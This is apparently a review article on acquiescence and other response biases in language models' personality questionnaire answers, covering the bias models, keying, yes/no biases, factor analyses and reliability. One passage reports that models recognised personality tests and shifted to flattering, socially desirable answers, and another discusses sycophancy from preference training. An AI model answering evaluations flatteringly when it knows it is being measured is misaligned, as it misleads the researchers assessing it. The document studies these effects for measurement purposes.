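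Meyer and colleagues' own estimates also point to small trait differences. The models they tested cluster near the midpoint on every trait and differ mainly in bias. This doesn't quite match the prosocial profile that Tosato and colleagues found, perhaps because many of the models were much smaller, with half of the panel having no more than about 7.5 billion parameters. But in both cases, low trait variance could explain much of the high bias share.

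Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, did find differences between models when they analysed how models rated words on 14 dimensions, such as how pleasant or how moral a word is. After separating out what the models agreed on and each model's general preference for high or low ratings, they attributed between 4.8% and 34.0% of the variance, depending on the dimension, to how particular models rated particular words. These percentages aren't comparable with the bias share, because the total variance includes differences between words. They do show that models can differ consistently in ways that a directional bias doesn't explain. Small differences in questionnaire scores may therefore reflect the questionnaires as much as the models.

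To judge whether the bias is large, we have to compare its absolute size with the bias in people. Sühr and colleagues' results include this comparison. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a bias of 1.5, a figure that does not depend on how much models differ in their traits. Almost nobody in a sample of a million people had a bias that large.

Meyer and colleagues compared newer models with people in two ways. The first comparison used the median of individual people's absolute bias. Proprietary models matched this median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, had about twice as much bias on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Open-weight models were more biased than proprietary ones. The second comparison used an average human, whose answer to each item is the mean across all respondents. Both groups of models were consistently more biased than this average human.

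Neither comparison is entirely fair. The first overstates people's bias because it counts random variation in their answers as bias. If noise shifts each answer by about a point, an estimate based on 60 items will typically be off by about 0.13 points, even for someone with no bias. Meyer and colleagues prefer the second comparison because averaging removes this noise, but averaging can also cancel out real biases in opposite directions. If half of all people had a *b* of +0.3 and the other half had a *b* of −0.3, the average would show no bias even though every person was biased. The human figure of 0.09 in the comparison of profiles comes from this kind of average, so it doesn't show that a typical proprietary model is two and a half times as biased as a typical person.

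The objection is therefore stronger for some models than for others. Open-weight models, at least those with up to 70 billion parameters, seem to have similar traits and an unusually large bias. The best proprietary models in the study were probably somewhat more biased than a typical person on some traits and about equally biased on others. If bias still accounts for most of the differences in their scores, the main reason may be that their traits hardly differ.

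When the bias share is high, a questionnaire made up mostly of forward-keyed items will rank models largely by bias, whatever the reason for the high share. The reason matters more for what a better questionnaire could achieve. Removing the bias will reveal real differences between models if they differ greatly in both trait and bias, but will leave very little to measure if they hardly differ in the trait.

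### Measurements on newer models

In March 2026, Juan Manuel Contreras tested 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. On the extraversion scale of the BFI-44, the models averaged 3.89 on the forward-keyed items and 3.26 on the reverse-keyed items after recoding. This gap of about 0.63 is close to GPT-4's agree bias in 2023, although that was measured with a different questionnaire and the 0.63 covers only one trait. Contreras singled out extraversion because its reverse-keyed items fitted badly with the rest of the scale, so the other traits probably had smaller gaps. Contreras had no human answers to the same items for comparison, so some of the gap could come from the items' wording.

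The later study *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) covers more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work and their attitudes to change in their organisations. The researchers gave 47 text-generating models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and position, and asked the models to answer as each person would. Thirteen of the 68 items were reverse-keyed. They measured acquiescence with an index that balances forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

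The median model leaned towards agreement by 0.21 of a human standard deviation. This bias is small compared with that of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, perhaps not only because the models are newer. They were playing real people instead of answering in their default state, and they answered all 68 items at once, so they could make later answers consistent with earlier ones. The result is good evidence about models as stand-ins for survey respondents, but weaker evidence about the models' own scores.

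Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found that every model separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items less than people did. A bias towards agreement could cause this, but so could staying close to the middle of the answer scale, because a respondent who does that will give similar answers to opposite statements without favouring agreement or disagreement. Their earlier study of 37 models, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), found that models used less of the scale than people did. The standard deviation of the answers within one completed questionnaire was 0.79 for models and 1.19 for people.

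*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong biases in current models on yes-or-no questions about logic, including in models that reason step by step before they answer. Some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". These questions have correct answers, so giving either answer too often is an error and can't reflect an unusual personality. Opposite biases offset each other when researchers summarise many models in one figure, so individual models can have large biases even when the median is as low as 0.21.

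## Agreement told apart from other answering biases

A model may agree with both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" only because it favours the number 4, which means agreement on that questionnaire. The bias *b* in the additive model does not distinguish this preference from a tendency to agree, since it records only that answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items shift in the same direction. The difference matters when correcting scores, because reversing the answer scale for half the items cancels out a preference for the number 4 but not a tendency to agree.

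The table compares acquiescence with four other sources of distorted answers. In the last column, the researcher flips the scale so that 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement.

| Source | Forward-keyed item | Reverse-keyed item | Flipped scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Agrees | Agrees | Still agrees, now with a low number |
| Preference for a word, such as "no" | "No" | "No" | Still "no", wherever the word appears |
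| Preference for a position or label, such as 5 | 5, meaning agreement | 5, meaning agreement | Still 5, now meaning disagreement |
| Social desirability bias | Agrees if the trait is attractive | Disagrees if the trait is attractive | Same opinion, opposite number |
| Misread negation | Answers accurately | Answers as if "not" were missing | Same opinion, opposite number |

Flipping the answer scale shows whether a model prefers a particular number or position in the list. It does not separate a preference for the word "no" from a habit of disagreeing. That requires a question where "no" signals agreement, such as "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Social desirability bias is harder to notice than these other biases because it usually produces consistent answers to opposite items.

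### Tests of a preference for "no"

In 2024, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues ran the first explicit test of acquiescence in language models. They rewrote two-option survey questions as leading yes/no questions that began with phrases like "wouldn't you say". The models' answers changed, but in no consistent direction. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun argues that the test was too small, with 176 questions on acquiescence, and that "yes" is an ambiguous reply to "wouldn't you say".

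Braun's study put 7,595 questions to GPT-4o and four open-weight models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some tasks were mainly linguistic, such as deciding whether a sentence contains a definition. Each question had five phrasings. For a question about whether a clause was valid, the neutral phrasing offered two named options, "Valid" and "Void". The other four asked whether the clause was valid, "do you agree" that it was valid, "don't you agree", and "do you disagree". An acquiescent model should endorse the first option, here "Valid", more often when the question suggests it.

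In English, the models showed the opposite of acquiescence. Compared with the neutral phrasing, the plain yes/no question increased rejections of the first option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model, and "do you agree" increased them by 29% to 187%. The German and Polish answers showed no clear pattern. Braun also reports that "no" became more common in four of the five models when the question was "do you disagree", where "no" means agreement, and concludes that the models favour the word "no" itself.

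The published counts don't support that last step well. Under the neutral phrasing, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option for 2,915 of 3,394 English questions. To express the same judgements when asked "do you disagree", it would have had to answer "no" 2,915 times, but it did so only 1,390 times. Braun compares the 1,390 with the 479 times the model had chosen the second option, which gives a rise of 190%. When answers with the same meaning are compared, all five models answered "no" less often than consistency would require, by 31% to 85%.

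A model that answers by content says "no" to exactly one question in each pair of "agree" and "disagree" questions, so half of its answers should be "no". In Braun's data, the share was 35–40% for the four open-weight models, which therefore leaned towards "yes" on these two phrasings, and 51% for GPT-4o, which showed no clear leaning.

The neutral phrasing also biased answers. In a task about whether contracts limit liability, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses, although that option was correct for only half. With the plain yes/no question, accuracy rose from 50% to 80%, so some of the extra "no" answers corrected an earlier lean towards the first option or its label. Braun's study is good evidence that phrasing changes these models' answers a great deal, but it doesn't establish a general preference for "no", and it can't rule out acquiescence.

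In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) found that models give too many negative answers to yes/no questions. They found that this bias, too, depends more on the prompt's format than on what a negative answer means.

### Separating word, position and agreement

Braun's prompts always listed "Yes" before "No", so a preference for the word "no" would look the same as a preference for the last option. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the two preferences by varying the answer words and their order independently. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families gave about 1.35 million answers to questions about 20 moral dilemmas. Half the questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action and half asked whether the model opposed it. "Yes" came first in some prompts and second in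 others. Other versions replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

The results are differences in probability, on a scale from −1 to +1. In the ordinary yes/no test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning first, scored −0.91, meaning it was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it took a "yes" than when it took a "no". The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. When letters replaced the words, the model had no detectable tendency to affirm or reject whatever the question proposed. It was mostly avoiding the word "yes", which a researcher who saw only the ordinary test could have mistaken for a habit of disagreeing.

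GPT-5.6-Luna showed the reverse pattern. With its reasoning switched off, it scored only −0.08 in the ordinary test. But when the answers were letters, it tended to affirm whichever question it received, by 0.42, and the tendency persisted with other sets of labels. This is the closest thing to acquiescence in Huang's data. In the ordinary test, a bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled it out.

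These biases also respond differently to reasoning, which suggests that they are separate tendencies. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned at maximum length, its bias towards the last option shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias towards the word "no" remained.

On rating scales, the order and labels of the options also affect models' answers. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2024) gave personality tests to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models and found that the scores changed when they reordered the answer options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

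This leaves some doubt about which bias Meyer and colleagues measured in their 56 models. In the gambling tasks it was a preference for a label or position, but on the personality items it could be either that or acquiescence. They flipped the answer scale in some conditions, and the models' apparent consistency still depended on how the items were keyed. Acquiescence would produce this result, but so would a preference for a number, because a model that favours 5 will give similar answers to opposite items on either scale. Comparing each model's *b̂*, measured in terms of agreement, before and after the flip would distinguish the two, because acquiescence would leave its sign unchanged and a preference for a number would reverse it.

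Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale on half of a questionnaire's items as an easier alternative to writing reverse-keyed ones, and note that nobody has tested this. It should work if the models favour particular numbers or positions. It would fail for a model that tends to agree, since it would choose high numbers on one half of the items and low numbers on the other, agreeing with both.

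### Contract clauses and self-descriptions

Even a firm result about contract clauses might not apply to personality items such as "I am introverted". Most clauses have a correct classification, and a model that can identify it has less room for bias. Huang's dilemmas have no agreed answers, but there too the biases nearly disappeared where a model strongly favored one answer, and they were largest where it was almost evenly split. Some personality items probably produce a similar split, because they ask about things that a model does not do. Meyer and colleagues give the example "I like to go to parties".

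The answer format also matters. A yes/no question forces an undecided respondent to one side, while a 5-point scale offers a middle option. Huang also asked the models to rate how acceptable each course of action was, on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Equivalent versions of these ratings typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, while the biases in the yes/no answers reached about 0.9. A preference for the word "yes" or "no" also can't affect a numerical rating unless the model associates that word with particular numbers.

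Braun's results are therefore compatible with those of Sühr and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 leaned towards agreement on a personality questionnaire. The same model could reject too many descriptions of contracts and still agree with too many descriptions of itself. Evidence from rating scales is more relevant to personality and value scores, while the yes/no studies mainly show which explanations researchers have to rule out.

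### Why desirable answers look like a trait

Social desirability bias is a rival explanation for high scores, but not for agreement with opposite items. Suppose a respondent shifts every answer by *s* points in the flattering direction on a scale for an attractive trait such as agreeableness. The forward mean then rises by *s* and the raw reverse mean falls by *s*:

*F* = θ + *s* + *b*
*R* = 2*m* − θ − *s* + *b*

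The estimators from the additive model then give

θ̂ = θ + *s*
*b̂* = *b*

The whole distortion ends up in the trait estimate. A model with a true agreeableness of 3.0 and a desirability shift of 0.8 scores 3.8 with no sign of bias, and balanced keying does not correct it. When the bias share is calculated, differences between models in *s* also count as trait differences. The 10–19% of the variation that Meyer and colleagues do not attribute to directional bias may therefore partly reflect differences in how flatteringly the models answer.

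The result depends on the two kinds of items being opposites in attractiveness as well as in meaning. "I plan carefully" and "I enjoy being spontaneous" both sound good, so a respondent who wanted to look good might agree with both, and desirability would then appear as *b*. Value questionnaires such as the PVQ-RR contain no reverse-keyed items, and most of their portraits describe something admirable, so their raw scores also cannot separate a wish to look good from a tendency to agree.

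Experiments can reveal desirability bias by varying how much reason respondents have to care about looking good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) did this by varying how many items from a 100-item Big Five questionnaire a model saw at once. Each batch went into a new conversation, so the model could not see earlier batches.

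When GPT-4 answered 20 items at a time instead of one, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its extraversion score from 3.00 to 3.74, while its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. The other models shifted in the same direction. Going from one item to ten shifted Llama 3's scores by 0.98 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and Llama 2's by 0.18. These models are now old, and current ones may shift by different amounts.

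Salecha and colleagues suggest that the models recognised a personality test and adjusted their answers. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source of five randomly chosen items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as showing it five items, even when it saw only one. Making answers to several items fit together would also push scores away from the middle, and is a simpler explanation, but it can't account for the effect when GPT-4 saw only one item.

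The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire in two ways. With every item forward-keyed, GPT-4's average shift towards desirable answers was 0.76 points, close to its shift on the original questionnaire. With every item reverse-keyed, it was 0.37 points. Acquiescence alone would have raised all five scores on the forward-keyed version, including neuroticism, and lowered all five on the reverse-keyed one. Scores shifted in the desirable direction on both versions, so the shift was not simply acquiescence.

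It is less clear why the reverse-keyed version halved the shift. GPT-4 may also have become more acquiescent as it saw more items. In that case, under the additive model, the shift in the apparent trait would be midway between the two figures, at about 0.57 points. But the reverse-keyed version relied on negations, and GPT-4 may have overlooked some of them, which would move its answers to those items in the wrong direction. Overlooking about a quarter of the negations would be enough to halve the shift.

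In their main condition, Meyer and colleagues presented each item in its own conversation, and their models clustered near the midpoint on every trait. Most of GPT-4's scores were also fairly close to the midpoint when it was given one item at a time. Some of Meyer and colleagues' models might have looked more distinctly agreeable and calm if they had been given the whole questionnaire. It is doubtful that this would be a better measurement, since much of the difference could be desirability bias.

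### Overlooked negations

If a model overlooks "not", it should go wrong only on items that contain a negation, which makes this explanation easier to test than the others. Meyer and colleagues got almost the same result without the negated items. They also point out that the models had the same problem on the Barratt scale, an impulsiveness questionnaire with an explicit negation in only one of its 30 items.

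The check does not cover items reversed with an opposite instead of "not", such as "Keep in the background". A model could fail to connect that phrase with low extraversion, but it is hard to believe that the larger models would misunderstand such ordinary English. Overlooked negations remain a more serious concern in studies like Salecha and colleagues', where nearly all the reversal comes from the word "not".

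### Does training cause the bias?

After training a language model to predict text, developers train it further to behave as an assistant. This post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible replies and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Sühr and colleagues suggest that this could have caused the agree bias they found, because people may prefer replies that agree with them. This preference is also a common explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

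Meyer and colleagues doubt that post-training explains the bias. They argue that if post-training taught models to agree, the bias should point in one direction, but some of their 56 models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Social desirability would appear as trait, for the reasons above. The bias is not random either, since its direction and size were fairly stable for each model, especially within the same questionnaire.

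Only the variation in direction is much evidence against post-training as the cause. Stability rules out noise, and the negation check rules out one kind of misreading, but a habit learned in post-training would pass both tests. Even the variation in direction is not decisive, because developers use different data and methods, which could make one model agreeable and another cautious. Post-training could also push every model somewhat towards agreement while something else creates the differences between them, leaving some models below zero.

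A better reason to doubt the sycophancy explanation is that questionnaire items don't express the user's opinion, so a model that agrees with "I am introverted" isn't agreeing with the user. Huang makes a similar point about the moral dilemmas, whose prompts don't state a user's view. Training might still teach a general habit of saying yes that extends to questionnaires. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks than within either, which fits separate habits for particular formats better than one general habit.

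Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would test the training explanation more directly, because the two share the same initial training. If *b̂* is near zero in the base model and clearly positive in the post-trained version, post-training is the likely cause. If both versions have the same bias, it arose before post-training. Meyer and colleagues tested only post-trained models and list this comparison as future work.

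Studies of yes/no questions have distinguished agreement from other answering biases, with conflicting results. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas, while people did not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a model that answers "no" both when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay on the call.

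Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had a strong yes/no bias, but the base model and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, did not. This suggests that chatbot training, rather than further training in general, caused the bias. The chatbot version leaned towards "no", the opposite of what a preference for agreeable replies would predict.

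Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on factual questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. The tuned versions were less biased on average. The share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers moved closer to zero by 0.04 to 0.17, depending on the questions and the prompt. With the same dataset and prompt, all the models in a family leaned the same way, tuned or not. The direction of the bias therefore seems to come from something the base and tuned versions share, such as their initial training data. The direction also varied with the questions, as three of the four families leaned towards "yes" on one dataset and "no" on the other.

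The type of question may explain the conflict. Tuning can make a model better at factual questions, which leaves less room for bias. A moral dilemma, however, has no agreed answer, and chatbot training may make the model more cautious. Tjuatja and colleagues' results are also mixed. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, they found that training on human feedback made models less sensitive to wording changes that bias people, but more sensitive to changes that do not.

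None of these comparisons used forward-keyed and reverse-keyed personality items, so they do not show what causes the bias in questionnaire scores. A direct test would give both kinds of items to matched base and post-trained models, on normal and flipped scales. It should read the answers from token probabilities for both types of model, because base models often don't follow instructions to reply with a number. Testing versions saved between the stages of post-training would show whether *b̂* changes when a model learns to follow instructions or only when it learns from people's preferences.

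## What the bias does to factor loadings and reliability

Whatever its cause, acquiescence bias affects individual scores and also changes how a questionnaire's items correlate with one another, which distorts factor loadings and Cronbach's alpha. A strong bias can make a questionnaire look reliable when it barely measures the trait, or unreliable when it measures the trait fairly well.

### How bias changes the correlations between items

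Under the additive model, a forward-keyed answer is θ + *b* plus noise, and a reverse-keyed answer becomes θ − *b* plus noise after recoding. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of two recoded items is

keyed alike: σ²<sub>θ</sub> + σ²<sub>*b*</sub>
keyed oppositely: σ²<sub>θ</sub> − σ²<sub>*b*</sub>

Once reverse-keyed items are recoded, the trait makes scores on any two items rise and fall together. Acquiescence bias does the same to items keyed in the same direction, but it moves the scores of oppositely keyed items in opposite directions.

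Suppose the trait has a variance of 0.2, the bias 0.8 and the noise 0.5. The bias share is then 80%, just below the range that Meyer and colleagues found among language models. Each item has a variance of 1.5. Two items keyed in the same direction have a covariance of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.67, and two items keyed in opposite directions have a covariance of −0.6 and a correlation of −0.40.

On a scale of ten forward-keyed items, every pair correlates at 0.67, which gives an alpha of 0.95. On a balanced scale of ten items, 20 of the 45 pairs are keyed in the same direction and 25 in opposite directions. The average correlation falls to 0.07 and alpha to 0.44. By the usual standards, the forward-keyed scale's alpha is excellent and the balanced scale's is unacceptable, but the balanced scale measures the trait much better. The table shows the sources of the differences between respondents'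 total scores.

| Scale | Alpha | Trait | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 forward-keyed | 0.95 | 19% | 76% | 5% |
| 7 forward-keyed, 3 reverse-keyed | 0.67 | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| 5 forward-keyed, 5 reverse-keyed | 0.44 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 forward-keyed | 0.91 | 18% | 73% | 9% |

Alpha compares the variance of the total score with the variances of the separate items. On the balanced scale, the bias adds to the variance of every item but cancels out of the total, so it lowers alpha as noise would. Researchers can avoid this by averaging each forward-keyed item with a recoded reverse-keyed one and calculating alpha from the five pairs. The bias cancels within each pair, and alpha rises to 0.80, which is the share of the score's variance that comes from the trait.

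Deleting the items that lower alpha can make a questionnaire a worse measure of the trait, as the last row of the table shows. Deleting the five reverse-keyed items from the balanced scale would raise alpha from 0.44 to 0.91 but reduce the trait's share of the score from 80% to 18%.

### How alpha can turn negative

In a balanced scale of *n* items, each item has one more partner keyed oppositely than keyed alike. The average covariance is therefore

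σ²<sub>θ</sub> − σ²<sub>*b*</sub> / (*n* − 1)

Alpha is negative when the average covariance between items is negative. On a balanced ten-item scale, this happens when the trait variance is less than a ninth of the bias variance. At a bias share of 90%, the top of the range that Meyer and colleagues found, alpha on such a scale is exactly zero, regardless of noise.

A negative alpha can come from a calculation error, such as forgetting to recode the reverse-keyed items, but it can also be correct, and it doesn't mean that the score is worthless. If the trait variance in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.2, alpha would be −0.39, but the trait would still account for half of the variance in the total score.

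### When the first factor is the bias

Principal component analysis, a simpler relative of factor analysis, looks for the weighted sums of items, called components, that capture the most variance. The variance that a component captures is its eigenvalue. For a single scale, the covariance matrix of the raw answers is

*C* = σ²<sub>*b*</sub>**11**ᵀ + σ²<sub>θ</sub>**kk**ᵀ + σ²<sub>ε</sub>**I**

where **1** is a column of ones, **k** is a column with +1 for each forward-keyed item and −1 for each reverse-keyed one, and **I** is the identity matrix. In a balanced scale the entries of **k** add up to zero, so **1** and **k** are at right angles and each defines a component of its own. Their eigenvalues are

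bias: *n*σ²<sub>*b*</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub> = 10 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 8.5
trait: *n*σ²<sub>θ</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub> = 10 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.5

The other eight components contain only noise and have eigenvalues of 0.5. The largest component of this extraversion scale is therefore the tendency to agree, which accounts for 57% of the variance. Extraversion comes second with 17%. The order depends only on whether the bias variance exceeds the trait variance.

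The signs of the loadings distinguish the two components. In the raw answers, all ten items load on the bias component at 0.75. On the trait component, forward-keyed items load at 0.41 and reverse-keyed items at −0.41. Recoding the reverse-keyed items gives the trait loadings the same sign and the bias loadings mixed signs.

Published factor analyses seldom show this pattern clearly, because researchers usually rotate the components so that each item loads strongly on one and weakly on the others. In the example, varimax, a common rotation, would produce one component for the forward-keyed items, which load on it at 0.82, and another for the reverse-keyed items. Each item would load at only 0.24 on the other component, so a researcher could easily mistake the two components for two traits.

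Positively and negatively keyed items can also load on separate factors when people answer them. *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* reports a two-factor analysis of 40 items on bad habits of thinking. The positively keyed items all loaded mainly on one factor and the negatively keyed items on the other, except for one item that fitted neither. The positively keyed items also correlated at 0.64 with conspiracist thinking, and the negatively keyed ones at only 0.22. Acquiescence would produce such a gap if agreeing with items also raised the conspiracist thinking score.

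*Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* attributes a similar result to acquiescence. The scale measures whether people think they control what happens to them. In a representative sample of German adults, a single factor fitted the answers poorly and two factors fitted well, but a single factor combined with acquiescence fitted almost as well. The data alone were not enough to decide between these explanations, and the paper favoured acquiescence because it was the simpler one.

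### How unrelated traits come to correlate

A respondent who tends to agree does so on every scale of a questionnaire. If two unrelated traits are each measured by ten forward-keyed items with the variances above, their scale scores correlate at 0.76 solely because they share the bias. If one scale had only forward-keyed items and the other only reverse-keyed ones, the correlation would be −0.76.

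More generally, the bias adds σ²<sub>*b*</sub>(1 − 2*p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − 2*p*<sub>2</sub>) to the covariance of two scales' average scores, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the scales' shares of reverse-keyed items. With the variances in the example, intellect (three of ten items reverse-keyed) and emotional stability (eight of ten) on the IPIP 50-item markers would correlate at −0.43 even if the two traits were unrelated. If either scale is balanced, the added term is zero.

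Research on people describes the same distortion. Acquiescence can exaggerate relationships between constructs measured with positively worded items and understate those between constructs measured with inversely worded ones, according to *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited*.

A shared bias is an even greater problem when researchers factor-analyse all the items together, because the bias affects every item while each trait affects only its own. The BFI-2 has 60 items, 12 for each trait. With the variances in the example, the bias component would have an eigenvalue of 48.5 and each trait component only 2.9. The bias would be the largest component whenever its variance exceeded a fifth of a trait's. Among people, the bias shares of 9–16% put this ratio between a tenth and just under a fifth, close to the threshold. This helps explain why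 the Japanese validation of the BFI-2 needed an acquiescence factor.

### Factor analyses of models' answers

Sühr and colleagues looked for the five traits in the BFI-2 answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They collected 100 completed questionnaires per model in each of three settings. In two settings, the models answered as 100 personas, with each item presented either alone or after the earlier items and answers. In the third, the researchers used no personas and instead fixed the answer to the first question to create variation. They then extracted five components from the raw answers and applied a varimax rotation.

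In human data, the items for each of the BFI-2's five traits load on their own component, with opposite signs for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Sühr and colleagues did not find this pattern in any of the models they tested, in any setting. With personas, only GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, and only to a limited extent. Without personas, GPT-4 separated them even less, and Llama 2's answers mostly formed two components.

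A strong directional bias would produce this weak separation. The missing blocks are harder to interpret, because if the bias takes up one of the five components, only four remain for five traits. A model with a strong bias could then fail this test even if it portrayed all five traits accurately. A hundred questionnaires is also a small sample for 60 items, so some of the disorder in the loadings is probably due to chance.

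Sühr and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor and tests how well the resulting model reproduces the observed correlations. They required a value of at least 0.95 on the comparative fit index (CFI), one measure of this fit. The table gives averages across the five traits, and the ranges cover the two settings with personas.

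| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.46–0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.50–0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

All the alphas reach the conventional minimum of 0.7, but none of the factor models fits the language models' answers. Sühr and colleagues conclude that these alphas cannot be interpreted as reliability, because alpha assumes that a single factor explains the answers.

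The one-factor model also fits people poorly, about as poorly as it fits GPT-4. Dividing each trait into its three facets (for extraversion, sociability, assertiveness and energy level) improves the fit for people and makes it much worse for GPT-4. But the version that Sühr and colleagues applied to the language models did not allow the facets to correlate. A language model that played an outgoing persona as sociable, assertive and energetic all at once would therefore fit poorly because its answers were too consistent across facets.

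For people, adding an acquiescence factor to the three facets made the fit acceptable or very close to it. For the language models, the software could not find a solution in any setting. This failure suggests that the human measurement model does not suit language models, but it is little evidence of why. Estimation can fail because the bias has an unexpected form, or because the measurement model has too many parameters to estimate from 100 questionnaires.

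Llama 2's alpha of 0.94 is hard to reconcile with its failure to separate forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items. On a balanced 12-item scale, the additive model allows an alpha that high only if the bias variance is less than about two-thirds of the trait variance. With bias that small relative to the trait, Llama 2 should have separated the two kinds of items. The results would agree if the alphas came from answers that had not been recoded, because the bias then raises alpha on a balanced scale instead of lowering it.

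A factor made up of reverse-keyed items also appeared in a different questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits with ten items each. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave it to GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 without personas, running each model 401 times at varying temperatures. In both GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. The newer GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items in every run, so its answers could not be factor-analysed. The confirmatory models did no better than those of Sühr and colleagues. For GPT-3.5 the software estimated correlations between factors above 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 it found no solution.

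If some runs tended to agree with items more than others did, the reverse-keyed items would move together in this way. But acquiescence doesn't explain everything odd in these answers. GPT-3.5's honesty-humility scores correlated at about +0.4 with all four dark traits on a second questionnaire, whereas the human correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. More than half of the honesty-humility items are reverse-keyed, so a run with more agreement should have scored lower on honesty-humility and higher on items like "I enjoy seeing people hurt", which would make the correlations negative.

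### Twenty-nine instruments

Meyer and colleagues tested the effect on reliability across 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait or facet. Five measured the traits of the IPIP-NEO-300 and 24 measured risk-taking. The share of reverse-keyed items ranged from zero to half. They measured apparent consistency as the average correlation between items after recoding.

The additive model predicts what they should find. On a long scale, the average covariance between recoded items is approximately

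σ²<sub>θ</sub> + σ²<sub>*b*</sub>(1 − 2*p*)²

where *p* is the share of reverse-keyed items. As *p* rises from zero to one half, the contribution of the bias disappears and only that of the trait remains.

Across the 56 models, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with apparent consistency. The average correlation between items was 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, where alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, and close to zero on balanced instruments. Among people, the same correlation between reverse-keyed share and consistency was only −0.41. People were less consistent than the models on the forward-keyed instruments and more consistent on the balanced ones.

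The drop in consistency is stronger evidence than the correlation of −0.95, which measures how closely the instruments follow a line, not how steep the line is. Even a small bias could produce a correlation near −1 if the instruments differed only in keying. But the fall in consistency from 0.61 to almost zero means that little besides the bias was making the forward-keyed items correlate with each other.

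Some of the difference could also come from the instruments' content, since many of the forward-keyed ones are questionnaires about risky activities, while the balanced ones include personality scales and gambling tasks. The confidence interval of −0.98 to −0.90 is too narrow because several of the 29 instruments are facets of the same questionnaire. The correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means on the IPIP-NEO-300 does not have these problems, since it compares items within the same traits, and it points to the same conclusion.

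Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis in ten prompting conditions. Eight conditions combined three choices: whether the model could see earlier items, whether the researchers recorded its written answer or its token probabilities, and whether they flipped the answer scale. In the other two, the researchers gave the model the answer history of each of 1,507 human participants and read its probabilities for the next answer. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions, and it was nearly the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. The proprietary models were tested only in the main condition, so these checks provide little evidence about whether leading models behave the same way under other prompts.

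### Behavioural tasks

Researchers sometimes prefer behavioural tasks to questionnaires because the tasks record what a respondent chooses instead of how it describes itself. Choices can also have a directional bias, which in the gambling tasks is towards option A or option B.

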